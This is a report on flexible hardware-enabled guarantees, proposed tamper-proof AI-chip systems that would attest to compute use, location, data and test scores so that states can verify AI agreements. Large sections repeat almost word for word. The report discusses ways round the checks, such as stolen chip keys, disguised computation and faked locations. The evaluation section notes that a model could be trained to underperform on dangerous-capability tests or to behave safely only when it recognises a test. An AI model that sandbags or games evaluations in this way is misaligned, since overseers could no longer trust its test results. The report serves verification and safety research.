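# Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for International Security Agreements on AI

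## What flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are and what problem they address

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed security system for AI chips, the data-center processors used to train and run AI models. It would add a small auditable processor to a chip to record or restrict what the chip does, and enclose both in a tamper-proof casing. A state with such chips could prove to a rival that it had kept an agreement on AI, such as a limit on the computation used for any one model, without handing over the model, data or code. The system could also enforce the agreement by blocking computations that would violate it.

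James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple developed the proposal in three April 2025 reports for ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview, and the second volume, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), covers the engineering. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (2025), Aarne and Petrie discuss agreements between states, where they expect the technology to have its most distinctive uses.

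### The trade-off between transparency and security

Governments that worry about AI may decline to restrain it because they cannot tell whether their rivals would do the same. When an interviewer asked JD Vance, the US vice president, whether the United States would pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might not pause. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses this exchange to illustrate what it calls the assurance dilemma, in which two adversaries may both want a deal but have no way to know whether the other will keep it.

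Inspection is the usual remedy, but states seldom accept enough of it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a model in which one state may arm in secret while another monitors it and can respond with sanctions, counter-arming or war. A deal to stop the arming would save both sides money, but it has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating not worth the risk (the transparency requirement), but little enough that the monitoring state does better by keeping the deal than by exploiting what it has learned (the security requirement).

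The transparency requirement has a simple form. Let k be the cost of one period of secret arming, λ the chance that it succeeds in that period, and τ the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Let W be what the cheater gets once armed, V what it gets if the deal collapses first, S the total value that the deal saves for both sides, and δ (below 1) the discount on the next period. Covert cheating does not pay when

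δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

The left side is the largest reward that compliance can earn, multiplied by the probability that cheating is detected. (The extra λ appears because successful arming is immediately visible in the model.) The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost. A larger prize W requires a higher τ, so no deal holds below a minimum level of openness. The security requirement sets a maximum, because more openness improves the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

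In the model, if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, the maximum would disappear and a deal would always be available, however strong the temptation to cheat. This matters a great deal for flexHEGs, because it suggests that the way to get more arms control is to make inspections reveal less. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring costs next to nothing compared with arming, and they concede that a high enough cost could prevent a deal on its own. Armored casings for a large fleet of AI chips might be expensive enough to call that assumption into question.

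The historical evidence comes from three settings that together account for almost 40% of the world's arms spending over two centuries, though this figure doesn't show how much of that arming the trade-off caused. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 and planned to resume them once sanctions ended, yet it kept obstructing inspections. The sites that inspectors needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards. They never limited armies or air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were.

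The closest historical precedent for a flexHEG is probably a sensor used to verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realized that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The later proposal put the sensor at one missile factory, where it showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without disclosing technical details of the permitted ones.

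AI looks like a hard case by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. They expect the trade-off to be severe when the forbidden activity resembles permitted activity and takes place beside other secrets. The same chips can train a permitted model or a prohibited one, and, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out, computations leave no physical traces for an inspector to find afterward. An inspector who read the logs and the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) could determine which kind had been trained, but would then hold what the inspected state most wants to protect. Nuclear inspectors can also time their visits by estimating how long a state would need to produce enough uranium for a weapon, but nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI capabilities.

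Coe and Vaynman suggest a trusted third party that sees everything and reports only whether a state complied. It is hard to find one that both sides believe is impartial and secure against infiltration. Petrie et al. propose the flexHEG as a substitute. Rival states would then have to trust a device and its makers instead of inspectors, which may or may not be easier.

### How a signed statement gets from a chip to a foreign verifier

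An AI chip performs enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Its firmware is the low-level software that controls the hardware, and the maker can replace it without replacing the chip.

A digital signature is a number that someone computes from a message using a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message and that the message has not changed since it was signed. The signature identifies the signer but does not show that the message is true. In attestation, a device uses its own private key to sign a statement about itself, typically including a short fingerprint of the firmware it is running. A verifier who has read that firmware and believes that the key has never left the device has good reason to believe the statement.

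The guarantee processor would make such statements. It sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out, encrypt what leaves, and sign reports about the chip's work. The secure enclosure protects the signing key. If its sensors detect a break-in, Petrie and colleagues would have it erase all secrets on both processors, including that key, and optionally blow microscopic fuses that leave the AI chip useless. They would keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

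Suppose two states have agreed that no model may take more than 10²¹ FLOP to train, a toy figure far below real training runs. A laboratory in one of them trains a model on three flexHEG chips, which contribute 3 × 10²⁰, 4 × 10²⁰ and 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to its intermediate results, recording how much computation went into them. The processor that receives those results checks the signatures and adds the figures to get 9 × 10²⁰. It then signs a less detailed receipt certifying that the model with a given fingerprint took less than 10²¹ FLOP. The laboratory can inspect this receipt before sending it abroad.

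The foreign verifier looks up the public key in a list of genuine devices, checks the signature, and compares the firmware fingerprint with source code that its own engineers have examined. Because a break-in should have destroyed the key, a valid signature is also evidence that the enclosure is intact. The verifier learns that the model stayed under the limit, but not the exact total, the training method or the weights.

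The reasoning fails if the list of devices contains a fake, if the firmware has a flaw, or if someone has opened the casing without triggering it. The receipt also covers only the model it names, so it would not cover a second model on undeclared chips. And a laboratory might bring in computation done elsewhere by disguising it as training data. Petrie and colleagues list this last problem as open but think further work will probably solve it.

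### Three things that "flexible" can mean

The name covers three properties, and they affect a promise between states in different ways.

One kind of flexibility is in what a device can prove. The guarantee processor is a general-purpose computer, so new software lets it support new claims: how much computation or data went into a model, how a model scored on a test, which devices hold its weights, or roughly where a chip is. Other hardware proposals do one job each. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse cite a US bill, the Chip Security Act, that would require location checks, and a RAND report on chips that need a license to run or that cannot join large clusters. Being able to prove more claims lets a state credibly promise more, and if the device only verifies claims, this gives outsiders no control over the chip. But software can't observe everything. For example, a model searching a computer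 system for weaknesses does the same work whether its user means to repair them or attack them.

The rules a chip enforces sit in its firmware, so an update can change them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working, with the interval itself adjustable. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse value updatable rules because knowledge of AI's dangers will change, and rules written today may turn out too lax or needlessly strict. The drawback is that a state agreeing to such rules accepts both today's limit and whatever an authorized update may bring later, while its rival has to worry that an update will loosen the limit.

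The last kind of flexibility is in who has authority over the rules. A chip accepts new rules only with the right signatures, and its designers can give the power to sign to the owner, one government, or a quorum of states (an agreed number out of a larger group). A quorum protects each member from rules written by a single rival. In *flexHEG*, a talk on 8 February 2025, Dalrymple (2025) wanted the authority itself to be updatable, so that a scheme could start with one country and become multilateral without a new generation of chips. This would also mean that control over a buyer's chips could pass to someone else after the sale.

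### Why the definition widened between 2024 and 2025

Dalrymple ("davidad") had the original idea, which was stricter than the current one. His chips would have enforced a jointly agreed set of rules entirely by themselves, with no software bugs and no way to tamper with them. They would have reported nothing to anyone, and no authority would have needed to know who owned them or where they were. The rules would also have limited future rules, so that no later update could turn the chips into surveillance tools.

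Two documents from August 2024 presented the idea to funders and engineers. One of them, the memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), required that the check be technically impossible to bypass without ruining the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without new hardware. The memo claimed that on-chip checking would remove the need for chip registries and human inspections, and judged compelling prototypes possible by the end of 2025. It rated the component technologies at readiness levels 2 to 6 on the usual nine-point scale and set a target of 7 or higher.

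*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the longer interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), made more cautious claims about how secure the result would be. It ruled out "phoning home", in which a chip sends information to an authority without its owner's permission and review. To guard against ever-tighter rules, it proposed that a quorum sign each update and that chips always be able to fall back on a permanently approved baseline ruleset.

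In February 2025, Dalrymple still held to most of the original conditions. He defined a flexHEG as hardware that could never be used for covert surveillance, whatever firmware it later ran, and that could work with no outgoing connection. The authority could withhold computation only under disclosed policies. He wanted updates to be possible as often as every ten minutes, for emergencies, and to be able to restrict future policies irreversibly.

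The April 2025 overview, which he co-authored, relaxed these conditions for reasons given in its Appendix A. Malicious intent is not visible on a chip, and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough to check them automatically, so some information has to reach some authority. The strict version also needed near-perfect software and casings, and Petrie and colleagues found it implausible that anyone could justify such trust in a technology before it was widely used. They therefore expected early versions to need occasional physical inspections, which require a register of who owns each chip and where it is. This reversed the memo's claim within eight months. They added that states might see binding international rules as a violation of sovereignty.

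Limits on future rules faced a separate problem, because engineers would have to write a formal language for rules, define in it what counts as a backdoor or as phoning home, and put the enforcement in a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct. Even then, those with the power to set rules might choose not to bind themselves. Losing these limits seems to me the most consequential loss, since they were meant to let rules change without breaking lasting promises.

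## What flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are and what problem they address

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed security system for AI chips, the data-center processors that train and run AI models. It would add to each chip a small auditable processor that records or restricts what the chip does, and enclose both in a tamper-proof casing. A state with such chips could prove to a rival that it had kept an agreement on AI, such as a limit on the computation used for any one model, without handing over the model, the data or the code. The device could also enforce the agreement by blocking computations that would break it.

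The proposal by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple spans three April 2025 reports commissioned by ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview. The second volume, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), covers the engineering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers agreements between states, where Aarne and Petrie expect the technology to have its most distinctive advantages.

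### The trade-off between transparency and security

Governments that worry about AI may still decline to restrain it because they cannot tell whether their rivals would. When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks of frontier AI became intolerable, he said he did not know, since China might not pause. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses this exchange to illustrate the "assurance dilemma", in which two adversaries may both want a deal but have no way to know that the other will keep it.

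Inspection is the usual remedy, but states seldom accept enough of it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why with a model of two states. One may arm in secret, while the other monitors it and can respond with sanctions, counter-arming or war. A deal to stop the arming would save both states money, but it must meet two requirements. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), yet little enough that the monitoring state does better by keeping the deal than by exploiting what it learns (the security requirement).

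The transparency requirement has a simple form. Let k be the cost of one period of secret arming, λ the chance that it succeeds in that period, and τ the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Let W be what the cheater gets once armed, V what it gets if the deal collapses first, S the total value that the deal saves for both sides, and δ (below 1) the discount on the next period. Covert cheating does not pay when

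δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

The left side is the largest possible reward for compliance, multiplied by the probability that cheating is detected. The extra λ is there because successful arming is immediately visible in the model. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost. A larger prize W requires a higher τ, so no deal holds below a minimum level of openness. The security requirement sets a maximum, because more openness can improve the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

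If monitoring revealed nothing of military use, the upper limit on acceptable monitoring would disappear, and in the model a deal would always be available, however strong the temptation to cheat. This matters for flexHEGs because it suggests that making inspection leak less would make more arms control possible. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring costs very little compared with arming, but they acknowledge that high enough monitoring costs could prevent a deal on their own. Armored casings for a large fleet of AI chips might cost too much for that assumption to hold.

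The historical evidence for the trade-off comes from three settings that together account for almost 40% of the world's arms spending over two centuries, though that share is not an estimate of how much arming the trade-off caused. Iraq kept obstructing inspections after it suspended its weapons programs in the mid-1990s. The sites that inspectors needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards. They never limited armies or air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had run.

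The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how compliance can be verified without disclosing sensitive details. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realized that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. A later proposal put a sensor at one missile factory, which showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without disclosing technical details of the permitted ones. That sensor is probably the closest historical precedent for a flexHEG.

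AI looks like a hard case by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. They expect the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets to be severe when the forbidden activity resembles permitted activity and takes place near other secrets. The same chips in the same hall can train a permitted model or a prohibited one, and, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out, computations leave no physical traces for an inspector to find. An inspector who read the logs and the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) might be able to tell which kind it was, but would then have what the inspected state most wants to protect. Nuclear inspectors can also time their visits by estimating how long a state would need to produce enough uranium for a weapon, but nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI capabilities.

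Coe and Vaynman suggest a trusted third party that sees everything and reports only whether a state complied. But it is hard to find one that both sides believe is impartial and secure against infiltration. Petrie and colleagues propose using the flexHEG instead. Rival states would then have to trust a device and its makers rather than inspectors, which may or may not be easier.

### How a signed statement gets from a chip to a foreign verifier

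An AI chip performs enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Its firmware is the low-level software that controls the hardware, and the maker can replace this software without replacing the chip.

A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message and that nobody has altered the message since it was signed. The signature identifies the signer but does not show that the message is true. In attestation, a device holds its own private key and signs a statement about itself, typically including a short fingerprint of the firmware it is running. A verifier who has read that firmware and believes that the key has never left the device has good reason to believe the statement.

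The guarantee processor would make such statements. It sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out, encrypt what leaves, and sign reports about the work. The secure enclosure protects the signing key. In the design Petrie and colleagues propose, if the enclosure's sensors detect a break-in, it would erase all secrets on both processors, including the key, and optionally blow microscopic fuses that leave the AI chip useless. They would keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

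Suppose two states agree to limit the training of any model to 10²¹ FLOP, a toy figure far below real training runs. A laboratory in one of them trains a model on three flexHEG chips, which contribute 3 × 10²⁰, 4 × 10²⁰ and 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to its intermediate results, recording the computation used to produce them. The processor that receives those results checks the signatures and adds the figures to get 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. It then signs a less detailed receipt showing that the model with this fingerprint took less than 10²¹ FLOP to train. The laboratory can review this receipt before sending it abroad.

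The foreign verifier looks up the public key in a list of genuine devices, checks the signature, and compares the firmware fingerprint with source code that its own engineers have examined. Because breaking into the enclosure should destroy the key, a valid signature is also evidence that the enclosure is intact. The verifier learns that the model stayed under the limit, but not the exact total, the training method or the weights.

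The reasoning fails if the list of devices contains a fake, if the firmware has a flaw, or if someone has opened the casing without triggering it. The receipt covers only the model it names, so it would not cover a second model on undeclared chips. A laboratory might also disguise computation done elsewhere as training data. Petrie and his co-authors list this last problem as open, though they think it is likely to be solvable.

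### Three things that "flexible" can mean

The name covers three properties, and they affect a promise between states in different ways.

The guarantee processor is a general-purpose computer, so new software lets it prove new kinds of claims: how much computation or data went into a model, how a model scored on a test, which devices hold its weights, or roughly where a chip is. Other hardware proposals each do one job. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse cite the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks, and a RAND report on chips that need a license to run or that cannot join large clusters. A state that can prove more claims can credibly promise more things, and if the device only verifies claims, this gives outsiders no control over the chip. But software cannot observe everything. For example, a model searching a computer system for weaknesses does the same work whether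 its user means to fix them or exploit them.

The rules a chip enforces sit in its firmware, and an update can change them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working, with the interval itself adjustable. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse value updatable rules because knowledge of AI's dangers will change, and rules written today may turn out too lax or needlessly strict. But a state that accepts updatable rules also accepts whatever an authorized update may bring later, and its rival worries that someone could loosen the limit.

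The last kind of flexibility is in who has the authority to change the rules. A chip accepts new rules only with the right signatures, and the designers can assign the power to sign to the owner alone, to one government, or to a quorum of states, meaning an agreed number out of a larger group. A quorum protects each member from rules written by a single rival. In *flexHEG*, a talk on 8 February 2025, Dalrymple (2025) wanted the authority itself to be updatable, so that a scheme could start with one country and become multilateral without a new generation of chips. This would also mean that control over a buyer's chips could pass to someone else.

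### Why the definition widened between 2024 and 2025

Dalrymple, also known as "davidad", proposed the original idea, which was stricter than the current one. He proposed chips that would enforce a jointly agreed set of rules entirely by themselves, with no software bugs and no way for anyone to tamper with them. The chips would report nothing to anyone, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. The rules would also limit future rules, so that no later update could turn the chips into surveillance tools.

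Two documents from August 2024 brought the idea to funders and engineers. One of them, the memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, set two requirements: it should be technically impossible to bypass the on-chip check without ruining the chip, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without new hardware. The memo claimed that on-chip checking would remove the need for chip registries and human inspections, and thought compelling prototypes possible by the end of 2025. It rated the component technologies at readiness levels 2 to 6 on the usual nine-point scale and aimed for 7 or higher.

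In the longer interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) were more cautious about how secure the result would be. They ruled out "phoning home", in which a chip sends information to an authority without its owner's permission and review. To guard against ever-tighter rules, they proposed that a quorum sign each update and that chips could always fall back on a permanently approved baseline ruleset.

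In February 2025 Dalrymple still held to most of the original conditions. He defined a flexHEG as hardware that could never be used for covert surveillance, whatever firmware was later installed, and that could work with no outgoing connection. The authority could withhold computation only under disclosed policies. He wanted updates to be possible as often as every ten minutes, for emergencies, and to be able to restrict future policies irreversibly.

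The April 2025 overview, which he co-authored, relaxed these conditions for reasons given in its Appendix A. Malicious intent is not visible on a chip, and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for an automatic check, so some authority has to receive some information. The strict version also needed near-perfect software and casings, and Petrie and colleagues found it implausible that anyone could justify such trust in a technology before it was widely used. They therefore expected early versions to need occasional physical inspections, which require a register of who owns each chip and where it is. This reversed the memo's claim within eight months. They added that states might see binding international rules as a violation of sovereignty.

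To limit future rules, engineers would have to write a formal language for rules, define in it what counts as a backdoor or as phoning home, and put the enforcement in a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct. Even then, those with the power to set rules might choose not to bind themselves. The loss of these limits is probably the most consequential, since Dalrymple had relied on them to reconcile changeable rules with lasting promises.

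The broader definition keeps the open design and the updates, and basic functions still work without contacting a remote server, but enforced rules become one of several possible configurations. Petrie and his co-authors now think that chips set up only for verification, with no forced updates and perhaps with commitments that owners choose to make, come closest to the spirit of the original.

### What exists in late 2026

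Funding for flexHEGs has come mainly from private donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a grant round for research on feasibility and technical maturity, funded by Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson. Longterm Wiki's *To support work on prototyping flexible hardware-enabled [chip] governors, or "FlexHEGs"*, a secondary record, lists $500,000 in 2024 for the company Saturn Data. The same site's *General support of Standards Infrastructure Project* lists $564,000 from the flexHEG round for a project at another company, Earendil. Advocates are still asking for public money. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Washington think tank IFP, recommends a publicly backed research program in the style of DARPA, the US defense research agency.

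The 2024 interim report mentions a proof of concept under way, built from off-the-shelf components for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it spent on the AI processor. Its builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. IBM and Private Machines already sell tamper-responsive enclosures with the highest US government rating for such hardware, but these protect small cryptographic processors, which give off much less heat than an AI chip. Petrie and colleagues reported in April 2025 that no standard existed for tamper protection suited to AI chips. Some commercial AI chips already offer a form of attestation.

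The memo's target date has passed, and as of October 2026 there appears to be no public report of a finished flexHEG. Nobody has shown an AI chip and guarantee processor working together inside an enclosure that could withstand attack by a determined state, and no group of rival states has jointly inspected a flexHEG design or production line.

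## Turning a promise between states into a claim a chip can check

A guarantee processor can only check a promise about something it can measure, such as "no model trained on these chips took more than 10²⁵ FLOP". Negotiators would have to translate a broader promise, such as "we will not build dangerous AI", into limits of this kind. These limits would not fully capture the promise, because the computation behind a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Limits in FLOP also go out of date, which is a problem for whoever controls the updates.

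Petrie and colleagues list checkable claims, which they call rough sketches. They are not confident that all of them would be practical. The main ones are below, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Claim | The device records | The verifier learns | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| These chips are in the agreed region | Time for a signal to travel to a landmark and back | Each chip is within some distance of the landmark | The exact site and the work done there |
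| This model took less than L FLOP to train | Computation behind each intermediate result | The total is under L | The exact total, the method and the weights |
| This model used only approved data | Amount and fingerprints of the data | The data match an approved list, or stay under a limit | The data, except from the auditor who approved them |
| This model scored S on a test | Fingerprints of the model and the test, and the score | The score | The weights (from the tester) and the questions (from the developer) |
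| This model runs only with agreed safeguards | Where the weights went and which software ran with them | Every copy is on an approved device with its safeguards on | The weights and the users' prompts |
| These chips trained nothing above L FLOP | All work and all idle time | No recorded work broke the limit, and no time is missing | What the work was |

### Location

To locate a chip, a landmark (a trusted computer at a known place) sends it a message. The chip signs a reply with its private key, and the landmark times the round trip. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a one-millisecond round trip puts the chip at most 150 km away. Light travels at about two-thirds of that speed in optical fiber, which reduces the distance to about 100 km.

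A verifier must account for both figures. Suppose the agreed region extends 400 km from the landmark. An honest chip at the edge, connected by fiber, needs at least 4 milliseconds to reply. In practice it needs more, because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delay. But a cheater with a radio link could reply in 4 milliseconds from almost 600 km away. Petrie and colleagues expect these checks to be precise only to the level of a country in most cases, though a landmark close to the chip could make them much more precise.

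The owner can delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. This works for a promise to keep chips inside an area. If the owner has promised to keep them away from a site, the owner has to show that they are close to somewhere far from it.

A cheater's best option is probably to steal the chip's key, since a small computer next to the landmark could then answer for a chip on another continent. Location checks work on any chip that can reliably identify itself, but a flexHEG's enclosure would make stealing the key much harder. The check can also be quite private, because the chip can time its own messages to the landmark without identifying itself, then sign only the statement that it is in an allowed area.

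### Training compute

In the earlier example with three chips, the last processor could add up the figures on the receipts. In a real training run, chips constantly pass results back and forth, so adding up the receipts would count the same work repeatedly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives an example. Chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back with a receipt for 3,000. If A then adds its own 2,000 again, the total is 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000.

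In their solution, each receipt carries a list with one entry per chip. When a guarantee processor receives data, it copies any new entries into its own list, and where both lists have an entry for the same chip, it keeps the higher figure. In the example, A's list ends up with 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, however often the data goes around. The sum of the entries is the most computation that could have influenced the result. A processor can compare this sum with the agreed limit L and sign "less than L FLOP" without disclosing the list. For a million chips the list would be about 30 MB, which is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips typically exchange.

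Each chip must switch off and on again at the start of the run to clear earlier results from its memory. A developer could still bring in earlier computation disguised as training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect samples of the data and sign its fingerprint, or that the chips could accept only data whose fingerprint had been published months before, perhaps on a public blockchain. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, they calculate that a cheater who kept restarting from the last saved version would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷. The delay would also inconvenience an honest laboratory that wanted to train on recent data.

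All of this depends on accurately counting each chip's work. The guarantee processor might read the chip's performance counters, examine the instructions sent to it, or estimate the work from its power use. It could then recompute a random sample of the results to check that the chip followed its instructions. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be able to keep up with one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of compliant training among the mechanisms that do not yet exist in a form suitable for governance.

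### Data and training methods

Guarantee processors could count training data much as they would count FLOP, and could put a fingerprint of the data on each receipt. The developer could later show an auditor the data that match the fingerprint. To prove that a model was never trained on certain data, such as research on pathogens, the developer could prove that all its training data came from datasets that an auditor had already checked.

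Someone then has to read the data, which exposes secrets to a rival. Petrie and colleagues suggest that when a check needs human judgment, an inspector could study the records in a controlled room, under the developer's supervision, and leave with only what they remember. An AI agent might one day do this job and report only its conclusion.

Claims about training methods are harder to check. To show whether a developer used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), the devices would need a record of the operations and how they connect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this record would grow by about 10 KB per second for each chip, or 1 GB per second for 100,000 chips. The amount of computation is one of the few properties that the devices can reduce to a short list during the run. To check most others, the chips would have to analyze the record together. The result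 might not be very useful either, because nobody yet knows which training methods make a model safe.

### Evaluation results

Records of training give only limited evidence of what a model can do, so Petrie and colleagues think tests of the finished model are often more useful. But during a test, the developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the tester wants to keep the questions secret so that the developer can't train the model on them. Until recently, either the developer had to share the weights or the tester had to share the questions, as Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*.

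Engineers have already built private evaluations on commercial processors, using enclaves. An enclave is a protected area of a processor that encrypts its own memory and can attest to the software it is running. (It is a feature of the chip's electronics, whereas the secure enclosure of a flexHEG is a physical casing.)

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these systems, built on an Amazon enclave. The auditor and the developer each check the enclave's signature, then send the enclave the encrypted benchmark and model. The enclave runs the test and signs a single score, along with fingerprints of the model and the benchmark, for a public log. The prototype tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The researchers had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave, and it answered 51.4% of general-knowledge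 questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for a less compressed version on an ordinary GPU.

The prototype was also slow, because Amazon's enclaves run on general-purpose processors. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, against 202 on the GPU. The price per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without one, and $0.12 on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU matches the price without the enclave. With the enclave, the cost was about 48 times that of the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected an enclave on a GPU to reduce the overhead to perhaps 5 times.

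Google has since tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its proprietary models, in a GPU enclave on an Nvidia H100 in its own cloud (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026, *Double Blind Evals*). Some of the confidential prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, and others, about harmful content in a Singaporean context, came from Singapore's AI safety institute. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at under 5%, citing earlier work. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute used only public material, testing the old model GPT-2 on part of a public biology dataset (OpenMined, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*).

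The main difficulty was that both sides may have secret code as well as secret data, and neither wants unknown code near its secrets. The software therefore lets each party black out parts of its code. The enclave restricts those parts to an approved list of functions, such as adding or multiplying arrays of numbers, none of which can send data out. The rest of the software is open, so anyone can rebuild it from source and check that its fingerprint matches the one the enclave signed.

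The pilot comes close to what two states would want, and a government body was one of the testers. But it relied on an assumption that rivals might reject. Trask and colleagues explain that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break the secrecy. Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the testers were relying on the chip makers. Singapore can presumably accept that, but a Chinese institute testing an American model probably could not, because the chip makers are American too. Petrie and Aarne add that, when they wrote, Nvidia did not claim its enclaves could resist sophisticated physical tampering.

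A genuine score can also mislead. A developer could train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous skills, or to behave safely only when the questions look like a test. Secret questions make this harder, but a model might still recognize the general style of a test. A high score on a dangerous skill is good evidence that the model has it, but a low score, which a state would want to show its rival, is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. They think flexHEGs could plausibly verify that nobody had trained a model to underperform, but that this would be hard to do without exposing the training.

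### Deployment conditions

A state may want to promise that a model in use runs only in certain places or only with certain safeguards. A flexHEG could support this by encrypting the weights with the receiving device's public key, so that no other device can read them. Each device would log where it sent the weights, and the combined logs would support a claim such as "the weights of this model have only ever gone to this set of devices". A state could use this claim to show that its civilian models run only in known civilian data centers, and so are not secretly in military systems.

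The devices could also sign receipts while the model is answering users, recording which model ran and which safeguards ran with it. In a similar step in Schnabl and colleagues' design, the user receives signed evidence linking the answer to a particular model and its audit score, and can keep the prompt private. In principle, developers could replace trust in hardware with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove mathematically that a computation was correct without disclosing its inputs. But Schnabl and colleagues describe that approach as orders of magnitude slower, and *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) also treats its overhead as prohibitive.

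The guarantee weakens if a developer can export unencrypted weights, because others can then train them further or combine them with other models on ordinary chips, and the result may exceed the agreed limit. Petrie and colleagues doubt that this would add more capability than about a tenfold increase in computation would. They suggest setting a cautious threshold for which models may leave the system.

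### Proving that nothing else happened

A state can prove that it ran a permitted job by showing the receipt. To prove that it never ran a forbidden one, it has to account for all the time on its chips. In compute accounting, the receipts for every job and the signed records for idle chips have to add up to the full capacity of the data center.

The arithmetic resembles what regulators might ask of cloud companies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses audits in which a cloud company would calculate each customer's use as

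computation = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips,

and support the figure with billing records. An agreement between rivals would need signed receipts in place of the billing records, and would have to compare the sum with what the chips could have done.

Here is an illustrative example. Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Thirty days are about 2.6 million seconds, so the capacity for the month is

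10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 × 10⁶ = 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

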